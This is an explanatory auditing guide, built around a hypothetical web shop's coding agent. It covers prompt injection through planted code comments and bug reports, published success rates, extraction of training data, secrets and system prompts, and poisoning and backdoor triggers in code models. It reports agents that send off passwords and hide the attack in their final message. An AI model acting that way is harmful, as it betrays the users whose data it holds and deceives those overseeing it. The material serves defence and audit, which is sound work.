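SQL injection has a similar cause, but programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two. Developers train models to prioritize trusted instructions, and a scaffold can label outside text as data, but Munir and colleagues cite research showing that current models don't reliably keep instructions and data apart. Even a person may struggle to distinguish them in code, because a comment asking for a change may come from a colleague who wants it made.

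What an attacker can gain depends on what the agent can access. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a developer's report on its tests of the model, Anthropic warns that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same hidden text can work on every agent that reads it. The shop's agent meets both conditions because it can open the file containing the password and send web requests.

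Munir and colleagues measured the effect of planted comments on ten open coding models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. When a comment in the code asked for something insecure, between 77.4% and 92.3% of a model's answers contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% in ordinary tasks without such a comment. Depending on the model, 86% to 91% of the flawed answers to planted comments had a weakness rated high or critical. Training a model to follow instructions made little difference, as the average rate of flawed answers was 86.5% for untuned models and 84.5% for tuned ones. The best of the tools the researchers used to check the finished code missed about a third of the flawed answers.

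The ordinary and attacked tasks differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the exact effect of the comment, though different tasks are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The results also don't carry over to commercial agents, because the researchers did not test closed models or complete coding assistants. Nor did they measure how often a hostile comment would reach a developer's project or how often the developer would accept the resulting code.

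### From a planted instruction to a score

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, worked with government institutes and AI developers to hold a large public competition that tested commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios. Each specifies an ordinary task, one place where the attacker can write, a harmful action and the criteria for success. Fifteen scenarios are about coding and use copies of open-source repositories and transcripts of real coding sessions. In these, the attacker can write in places such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change.

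In a scenario based on the voucher bug, the agent's task would be to fix the bug, the attacker's text would be in the bug report, and the harmful action would be sending the password. A program can check the agent's tool calls to see whether it sent anything. Dziemian and colleagues used this kind of check in most scenarios. In most of them, a language model also rated whether the agent's final message hid the attack, so an attack that counted as successful was usually one in which the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Few users would notice such an attack, because the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long to read.

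The attacks may be fixed or adaptive. A fixed set is easy to rerun and gives every model the same test, but it goes out of date as developers learn to block its attacks. An adaptive attacker, who may be a person or a program, revises the injected instruction based on how agents respond. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have broken defences previously reported to have an attack success rate of 0%.

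Researchers report the outcome in two ways:

- attempt-level rate = successful attempts / all attempts
- scenario-level rate = scenarios with at least one success / all scenarios

The attempt-level rate measures how often a single planted instruction works. The scenario-level rate measures how many kinds of situation a persistent attacker can exploit. It rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the auditor also reports that number. An auditor should also run every task without an attack, because an agent that refused to open bug reports would have a perfect score for resistance but would be useless to the shop.

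### What 464 attackers achieved

The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with some successes against every model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues published results for 37 scenarios, leaving out four from a trial round.

| Setting | Successful attempts |
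|---|---|
| Coding | 2.51% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 3.13% |
| Using other tools, such as email or shopping | 4.82% |

Coding had the lowest rate, but this doesn't prove that coding agents are inherently safer. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real sessions, and the researchers suspect that these resembled material from the models' safety training.

These rates count only hidden attacks, so they understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate, and hid the attack in about half of those cases. The rates are also lower because they include attempts that never got a verdict. Participants could try an attack freely and ask for a verdict only if it looked promising. They asked for 67,634 verdicts, and 12.8% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

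Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed set of attacks collected from weak models can make a strong model look immune, so an auditor should ask which models the attacks came from.

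The researchers call their rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But participants kept succeeding at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas, and a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

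### Results on a fixed set of attacks

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that covers coding, other tools and computer use together. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

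By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate was 0.4% for one attempt, double the July figure, and 4.8% for 15 attempts, more than double. Anthropic had also switched on filters that pass some requests to an older model, although similar filters made little difference to the newer Fable models on this benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. Its 15-attempt rate was 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use, so the combined figure overstates the risk for a buyer who wants only a coding agent.

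Anthropic's models did best in both rounds. In September, the strongest model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in publishing this comparison and helped develop the benchmark, but Gray Swan ran the September tests. The set-up probably didn't favour Claude much, since the Claude models ran without their safeguards against injection, while the other companies' models ran as customers get them, possibly with safeguards. Models do worse on attacks from a competition in which participants explored their weaknesses, so Anthropic reports only models that were not targets.

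OpenAI has published less detail, at least for older models. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports a test against a fixed set of known injection attacks. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures and found no figures in that card for how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. Buyers can use Gray Swan's results for current OpenAI and Google models, but the results combine several settings and don't show how well either company's own coding agent resists attack.

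### Results with an attacker that learns

For coding, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In September, Anthropic added a stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives results for models that reason before answering. The last column gives results with probes added. These safeguards inspect files and other tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction.

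| Attacker and date of results | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% |
| Earlier attacker, July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
| Earlier attacker, July | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% |
| Earlier attacker, September | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% |
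| Earlier attacker, September | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% |
| Earlier attacker, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Stronger attacker, September | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Stronger attacker, September | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |
| Stronger attacker, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |

A low attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In the July results, the rate for Opus 5 in coding was low enough to suggest that injection was almost solved. Two months later, a stronger attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts and reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

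Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive. The attacker trained on the test's own scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker wouldn't know the shop's set-up in advance and would risk detection with every attempt. These advantages are a good reason not to treat 90.93% as the shop's actual risk. But the test is also lenient in one respect, because Shade learned from earlier models and didn't adapt to the one being tested. Anthropic's earlier system cards reported on live competitions in which people directly attacked its newest model at the time, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5.

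Scores are hard to compare with older ones when the attacker changes. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate in coding was 0% over 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.03% for the later Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether both models faced the same attacker, so the rise could come from a harder test, a weaker model or both. A weaker model may explain part of it, since Anthropic reported, according to the blogger cozypet, that Opus 4.8 resisted injection less well than Opus 4.7 when safeguards were off. The 0% for Opus 4.6 also applied only to coding. When that model operated a computer through its screen, the rate was 17.8% and rose to 78.6% with repeated attempts.

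### When one safeguard weakens another

Opus 5's score rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September against what seems to be the same attacker, probably mostly because an older model gave many of the answers. In September, Anthropic ran the tests with its filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests switched on. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8 in these tests, answers instead of the one the user chose. Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid answers in the Opus 5 test and 95% in the Fable 5.1 test. No older model answered in place of Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5's score hardly changed between July and September.

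A filter against one kind of misuse therefore exposed users to prompt injection, because it passed their work to a model that is easier to trick. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests made to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through those answers. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model would have resisted the rest, because the filter didn't pick requests at random and those it let through may have contained milder attacks. An auditor could settle this by testing the model with the filter off, but would have to leave it on to learn what happens to customers.

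The handover made no visible difference on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled. Opus 4.8 was much weaker against Shade, possibly because Shade had been trained against earlier Claude models. An auditor who used only the fixed benchmark would have missed this weakness.

### Do more attempts multiply the risk?

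If every attempt had the same chance of success p, whatever happened in the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the July result for Opus 5, a single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but Gray Swan measured 2.0%. The same calculation overestimates the result for other models too.

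| Model and date | One attempt | 15 attempts, calculated | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The difference for Opus 5 in July is weak evidence by itself, because rounding matters for such small numbers. A true rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2%, and would give 2.2% over 15 attempts. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large for rounding to explain.

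The likely explanation is that successes cluster in a few scenarios. If 97 of 100 scenarios are perfectly safe and each attempt in the other three has a one-in-15 chance of success, the average success rate over all attempts is 0.2%. But an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario gets through in only about 1.9% of the scenarios, because further attempts in the safe ones never succeed and some successes fall in scenarios where an earlier attempt already succeeded. The coding results for Opus 5 in July follow the same pattern. If every scenario had been equally weak, a success rate of 0.56% per attempt would have led to a success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, but Shade succeeded in only 13.

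When successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios, a company whose work resembles the safe scenarios faces less risk than the average suggests, while other companies face more. In the imaginary example, the attacker has a 64% chance of success within 15 attempts at a weak scenario, even though the average is 0.2%. An audit report should therefore list the scenarios in which attacks succeeded and give measured results for repeated attempts instead of calculating them from a single one. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Calculating from the single-attempt rate would have predicted 99% for a hundred.

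The formula can also underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, because it assumes that attempt 15 is no more likely to succeed than attempt 1.

### What zero successes prove

The best published result comes from Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 on web browser tasks, which made ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. With auto mode on, none did. Auto mode combines the probes, which filter inputs, with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

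A zero can be luck, just as five clean runs can be for an unreliable agent. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 1,100 attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.27%. But if successes cluster in particular scenarios, attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, and the sample size may effectively be 110 scenarios. In that case, the result is compatible with up to 2.7% of scenarios of this kind having a weakness that ten attempts would find. The higher bound is safer for an auditor to report, because more attempts at the same 110 scenarios would not reveal a weakness that appears only in others.

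Even this bound applies only to situations and attacks like those in the test. The attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and in the competition, attacks on weaker models often failed against stronger ones. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be against new attacks. In July, no attacks had succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode across 129 browser scenarios either, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

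The coding results in both system cards cover the probes but not auto mode as a whole, so the zeros don't apply to the voucher repair. Outside testers have succeeded with attacks that a benchmark did not cover. A month after the Opus 5 results, Four Signals' *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) referred readers to an account of one such attack on Anthropic's coding agent.

### What to check besides the model

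Since no published test shows that a model will always resist prompt injection, an audit should also find out how much damage an agent could do after following a planted instruction. Dziemian and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their competition, and recommend systems that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from determining its next action. An auditor can check much of this without tricking the model.

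The auditor checks permissions first because they determine what an attacker could steal or break. The auditor lists what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send data, then looks for dangerous combinations. The shop's agent can read strangers' bug reports, open the password file and send web requests. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the attack on the password. The repair doesn't require the real password, so the shop could give the agent a test database with invented customers. Permissions can also differ between tasks, since an agent that only sorts bug reports doesn't need to change code.

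Isolation is easier to test than the model's judgment because the outcome doesn't depend on chance in the same way. The auditor runs the forbidden action directly, with the agent's permissions, and sees whether the sandbox blocks it. If a request to an unapproved address fails, it should fail no matter who wrote the instruction. The auditor has to repeat the check for each tool, since a sandbox may cover only some of them, as Bolin noted about Codex. The check is also worth repeating after updates, because a new tool can open a route that the old configuration closed.

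Isolation can't stop an agent from doing harm through actions it is allowed to take. The agent must be able to edit the voucher code, so an attacker may ask it to leave a vulnerability in the patch rather than steal a password. The main defence is then the security tests and reviews that catch honest mistakes, although an attacker can choose a flaw that they are likely to miss.

Approvals are the hardest of these controls to assess because they depend on someone recognising a bad action. An auditor can check which actions require approval and whether the person sees the exact command and its destination or only the agent's description. The description alone isn't enough, because the successful attacks in the competition usually left no trace in the agent's final message. In Claude Code, auto mode is now the default and a filter makes many approval decisions, so the auditor needs to know how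 often the filter allows harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones. A company whose staff approve actions can measure the same two rates by mixing into ordinary work harmless test requests that break its rules, then counting how many get approved.

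## What can be extracted from a coding model, and how is that checked?

An attacker can take something of value without reaching the web shop's agent, because anyone with an account can query the model behind it. "Extraction" can mean obtaining any of three things this way.

| What the outsider obtains | Who suffers | What an auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, such as licensed code, passwords and keys | The people who wrote the code or own the accounts, and customers who unknowingly use someone else's code | The model's answers, compared with its training data |
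| A copy of the model's abilities | The developer that paid for the training | Limits on use and the monitoring of accounts |
| The system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold gives the model | Mainly the developer | What the instructions contain, and whether any safeguard depends on their secrecy |

A planted instruction that makes the agent send off a password from the shop's own files is a case of prompt injection instead.

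### Why models repeat their training data

Each time a passage appears in training, the model's weights shift slightly to make it more probable. One appearance usually has little effect, but a licence notice at the top of thousands of files shifts the weights thousands of times, until the model can continue it word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) names heavy duplication as a frequent cause of exact recall.

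Passwords and keys get into training data because programmers leave them in public code. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted about 23.8 million of them in changes published on GitHub in 2024, and that 4.61% of the public repositories it scanned contained at least one. GitGuardian has an interest in a high count, but academic researchers have also found large numbers of these secrets, many of which still worked long after they were published.

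*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies to measure how much training data coding models reproduce. The researchers had CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 20,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a task. They then searched its training data for exact matches of at least six lines and found 40,125 different passages. A version with 110 million parameters, trained on the same files, reproduced 23,574. Passages that occurred more often in the training data also tended to appear more often in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.804 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical).

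Most of the extracted text was harmless. Of 381 passages that the researchers sorted by hand, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, the lines that load other software. But the 20,000 texts included 25 keys and 914 email addresses from the training data. CodeParrot was a weak model even then, solving under 4% of HumanEval's problems at the first attempt. The counts are therefore a poor guide to current models, though the link with repetition has held up better.

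### When does a match prove memorisation?

The usual test gives the model 50 tokens from a training file and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes. The length matters because the probability of a whole passage y after an opening p is a product:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) · P(y₂ | p, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

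If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, it will produce a given 10-token passage in about 35% of attempts but a given 50-token passage in only about 0.5%. A short match may therefore mean only that the text was easy to predict, as much of the text in code is.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model correctly continues text it has not memorised, using Wikipedia articles and the open model OLMo 2 32B. The model correctly continued 7.54% of its training passages for 10 tokens. It correctly continued comparable passages from outside its training data about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

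Their remedy is to compare each suspected passage with similar ones that can't have been in the training data. Suppose the shop thinks a model has memorised its discount function. The auditor collects N functions of the same kind and length, all written after the model's training ended, and measures how probable the model finds each of them and the shop's own. If k of the N score at least as high as the shop's function, then

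p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

A small p means that predictability is an unlikely explanation. With 99 comparison functions, p can't be lower than 1%, so a stricter standard needs more functions. The calculation is less reliable when the comparison functions don't closely match the shop's function. If the shop's function is simpler than the others, it will score higher for that reason alone.

Even text that a model has memorised may be impossible to extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²¹ of generating a 50-token passage from a book could be enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it, because unseen passages scored lower still. Nobody could make enough attempts to see such a passage appear. An audit should therefore check separately whether a model has memorised a text and whether anyone could realistically extract it. The first check matters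 to an author who wants to know whether a developer used a book, while the second matters more to the owner of a leaked key.

### What recent tests have found in code

A model can also reproduce a function's logic without its wording. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of copying in four open models, including two sizes of OLMo-3. From each collection, they picked up to 5,000 functions with logic that an author might want to protect. They gave the model only the function's first line and the code leading up to it. They then measured how much of the model's text overlapped with the original, and had a coding agent run both versions on about ten inputs to check whether they behaved the same way at least 80% of the time.

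To separate memorisation from coding ability, the researchers gave the same openings to a closely related model that had not yet trained on that collection. A function counted as memorised only if the later model reproduced it and the earlier one didn't. By this standard, the models reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions almost word for word. They reproduced the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% in code that was too different for the text comparison to detect. In one case, the training function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote a differently structured function that gave the same results for 80% of the inputs, while the earlier model's version matched on none of them.

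These percentages are small, but a model trains on many millions of functions. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are also uncertain, because the later model had trained on other material too and may simply have become better at programming.

Running the code takes two to five minutes per function, so a language model was also tested as a judge. The best judge caught 68% of the functions with matching behaviour and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Because only about 2% of the functions it judged really matched, a large share of its flags would be wrong. In 10,000 functions, it would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. A judge like this can narrow the search, but someone still has to run the code before accusing a developer.

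Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced without matching the text had few near-copies, but 83 other functions with similar meaning, compared with 14 for those it didn't reproduce. Developers commonly remove duplicate files before training, but this wouldn't remove near-copies or functions with similar meaning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) also considers it insufficient to remove only exact duplicates.

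This kind of test requires the training data and an earlier copy of the model, so outsiders can't repeat it on commercial models. Still, there is evidence that those models have memorised a lot. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four of them, despite their safeguards. For code, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, report recovering credentials from three commercial systems with only black-box access. They measured success rates on keys they had trained into open models, so the rates don't show how many real keys a commercial model holds.

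### When the shop receives someone else's code

If the voucher patch contains a function the model memorised, the shop may break a licence without knowing it. Open-source licences allow reuse on conditions, such as naming the author. Under a "copyleft" licence, anyone who distributes software built on the code must generally offer that software on the same terms.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested whether 14 models supplied the right licence when they reproduced open-source code. To identify copying, they compared a model's versions of functions from its training data with its versions of functions it had not seen, and looked for a level of similarity too high to be a coincidence. Even among the best-performing models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the output reached that level. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability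 to do so for copyleft code.

A software team could instead search for the origin of a patch after the model has written it. The tool described in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) picks the 100 most similar pieces of code from a large collection, then compares them with the patch in detail. It can find a source even if the model has renamed the variables, but it can't search training data that the model's developer keeps secret. Gurioli and colleagues stress that a similar source doesn't prove that the model memorised it, but a match is still a reason to check the source's licence terms.

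### Was a particular file in the training data?

Many code owners simply want to know whether a developer trained a model on their code. Membership inference is a way to estimate this from the model's behaviour, even if the model never reproduces the file. Auditors use the same idea when they test whether a model's training data was contaminated with benchmark tasks.

The simplest method calculates the model's loss on a single file, using the same formula as in training. A low loss means that the model predicts the file well, and the method classifies any file with a loss below a chosen threshold as training data. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, point out that this may work poorly for code because high probabilities may reflect grammar. In a Python loop, for example, "in" is likely to follow "for" whether or not the model has seen the file. One correction subtracts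 a smaller model's loss on the same file. Both models should predict common code well, but the larger one should have memorised more of the unusual parts. In the CodeParrot study, a similar comparison of two model sizes helped Yang and colleagues find memorised program logic, whereas the loss alone had revealed only licence notices.

Researchers dispute how well these methods work, partly because many test collections are flawed. As in the contamination test by Lau and colleagues, the files from outside the training data may be newer than those in it, so a method can appear to succeed by recognising their age. *FiMMIA* (2025) checks for this flaw by trying to tell the two groups apart without using the model, which should work no better than chance. Most of the recent text and image collections it examined failed the check.

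Li and colleagues tested nine methods on eight coding models, using 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++, and found that small edits such as reformatting, renaming variables or adding statements made detection worse. A developer who reformats code before training could therefore escape detection unintentionally. It is unclear whether a version with renamed variables should count as the same file. For a copyright owner it probably should, but most methods check only for the exact text.

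The threshold is also hard for an outsider to set when auditing a commercial model. Researchers can set it using files whose history they know, but an outside auditor usually has no such files, so they don't know how often the method would lead them to accuse an innocent developer.

### RepoMark, a test that owners prepare in advance

*RepoMark* avoids the unknown threshold by having owners mark their code before they publish it. The test works as follows:

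1. The owner's software picks a local variable in a file, say one that holds the number of items in stock, and generates 100 versions of the file, each with a different name for the variable. All of them run identically.
2. It chooses one version at random for publication. The owner keeps the others private. Long files get several marks, at most one per 100 lines.
3. When a suspicious model appears, an auditor measures how probable the model finds each of the 100 names in that place, and notes the rank of the published one.
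4. The auditor adds up the ranks of all the marks in the repository. If the sum is low enough, the auditor concludes that the developer trained on it.

The guarantee comes from the random choice in step 2. A model that never saw the repository can't favour the published name except by chance, so every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, and the average over many marks should be close to 50.5 and rarely far below it. For a repository with 30 marks, keeping the risk of a false accusation at 5% means accusing only when the average rank is roughly 42 or lower. The guarantee holds for any model, however it works.

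In the main experiment, the test detected 92.44% of the marked repositories that a small model had trained on, with the risk of a false accusation set at 5%. The best membership inference method detected 18.68%, and the best earlier marking method 53.79%. The test detected 73.79% of repositories with ten files and all of those with 50 or more. A developer could try to erase the marks by renaming variables. When the researchers did this as thoroughly as they could, the test still detected about two thirds of the repositories, and the resulting model was worse at programming.

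The 5% guarantee applies to one repository at a time. If a thousand owners tested a model that had used none of their code, up to 50 could get a false positive, so an owner who plans to go to court should choose a stricter limit. At 1%, the test still detected 84.94%.

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters, trained on each file twice. It is uncertain whether the rates would be as high for a far larger commercial model that may be trained on a file only once. The auditor also needs the model's output probabilities, which commercial providers usually withhold, though the researchers suggest that a court could order providers to release them. The method doesn't work for code that is already public without marks.

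The marks may be easier to notice than the paper claims. The paper measures this mainly by the probability a language model assigns to the altered code. In one of its examples, a variable for a stock count changes from "inv" to "patch", beside a comment about inventory. A programmer would probably find that odd, and some owners may not want such names in their code.

### Copying a model through its answers

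Model extraction means training another model on a large number of the original's ordinary answers, and it doesn't require any memorised secrets. An auditor learns little about this risk by testing the original model, because the model is meant to answer questions well. A request to repair a voucher function looks the same whether it comes from a shop or from someone collecting training material.

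A copier differs from other users in the number and pattern of requests, so an audit has to examine the service around the model. The auditor can ask how many requests one customer may send, whether that limit holds if the customer opens fifty accounts, and who looks into unusual use. With the provider's agreement, the auditor can also send bulk requests from test accounts and see whether anyone notices. The monitoring shouldn't react to volume alone, because a large software company, or an auditor running the same benchmark many times, also sends thousands of similar requests.

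The provider also decides how much information to return with each answer. Someone trying to copy the model learns much more from the probabilities of every possible next token than from the chosen token alone. But auditors need the same probabilities for RepoMark and most membership inference methods. A provider could give the probabilities to approved auditors and withhold them from ordinary customers.

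Query limits also protect training data, because a model reveals more memorised passages as it produces more outputs. In the CodeParrot study, 5,000 outputs contained 14,645 memorised passages, and 20,000 outputs contained 40,125. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that providers of large models restrict queries. However, a limit can only slow a patient attacker, and one exposed key may be enough to do harm.

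Copying is hard to prove afterwards, since two models can have similar abilities for other reasons. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, report that outsiders replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 for about $50,000, before OpenAI had fully released it. A new model may also resemble another because it was trained on code that the other model generated and people posted on public websites. The provider's records of who sent which queries are likely to be better evidence than a resemblance, so an auditor should check how long the provider keeps them.

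### Do leaked instructions matter?

In November 2026, a hacker known as Pliny published what he presented as the complete system prompt and tool descriptions of Claude Code, a little over two hours after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported the leak in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). The text had 953,659 characters, compared with 31,881 in the system prompt that Anthropic had published. About four fifths of the leaked text consisted of manuals for 44 kinds of task and descriptions of 128 tools.

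The article includes no confirmation from Anthropic. Models can also generate false instructions when someone presses them for the real ones, so an auditor should compare a leaked text with the provider's own copy before drawing conclusions from it.

Even if the text is genuine, the harm may be small. OpenAI already publishes the code that builds Codex's prompt. The hidden-key tests by Evertz and colleagues showed that telling a model to keep something secret doesn't work reliably, so a provider should expect its system prompt to become public and should keep passwords and keys out of it.

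A leak matters more if a safeguard depends on secrecy. According to the article, Claude can't delete files on a user's computer by default because the deletion commands fail, and reading about that block doesn't remove it. The leaked text also includes an instruction to ignore messages claiming that Anthropic has lifted Claude's restrictions, and an attacker who knows this can try a different pretext. An auditor can find out how much such knowledge helps an attacker by giving the system prompt to the people who test the agent's defences.

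Disclosure can also help customers. The article says that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise low-level code for AI chips, and that the instructions tell it to be less confident in such work. A company that wants to use Claude for this work would have good reason to ask Anthropic whether the article is right.

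## Can an audit find out that a model has been poisoned?

An attacker poisons a model by planting material in its training data that changes how the model behaves. Suppose a poisoned model repairs the voucher bug with a patch that rejects expired vouchers but copies the customer's text straight into a database query. An untouched model might make the same careless mistake, so an auditor who finds the flaw still has to work out whether somebody planted the behaviour behind it. Auditors can sometimes detect poisoning with published checks, mainly when they have the model's weights and the planted behaviour is simple, but none of these checks can establish that a model is free of poison.

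### How planted code changes a model

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) reports that developers usually collect training code automatically from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone can publish, and rarely check its security systematically. Later stages of training are vulnerable too. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, lists instruction tuning, in which a model learns from sample requests and answers, and training on human feedback. An attacker can also train a poisoned version of an open model and publish it as an improvement.

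Planted examples work in the same way as any other training data. If requests for a database query often lead to an unsafe query in the training data, the model learns to write unsafe queries. A backdoor adds a condition. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, describe a backdoored model as one that follows two different policies:

- p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if the trigger is in x
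- p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x), otherwise

Here x is the input and y is the answer. Without the trigger, the poisoned model writes the same code it would have written if it had not been poisoned, so its benchmark scores can stay high.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger. If a share q of requests contains the trigger, the chance that n randomly chosen test tasks all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000, a benchmark of 500 tasks has a 95% chance of not including it. If the attacker chose a signal that no test writer would use, adding more tasks doesn't help. Security tests have the same limit, because they can catch an unsafe query only if the model writes one during the test.

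Some poisoning needs no trigger. In the attack that Improta studied, the model writes insecure code for certain kinds of ordinary requests. A security test can catch the flaw if it includes such a request, but the flaw looks like any other insecure pattern learned from public code.

### How much poison does it take?

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration of poisoning code-completion tools. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) recount in *Poison with Style* that the attack made two models recommend weak encryption, but the fault was easy to notice because it appeared whenever a programmer used an encryption function. Later attacks were better hidden. Yan and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2024) used a language model to disguise the planted vulnerabilities so that static analysis tools missed them, which weakened the check that is easiest to run on both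 training data and finished patches.

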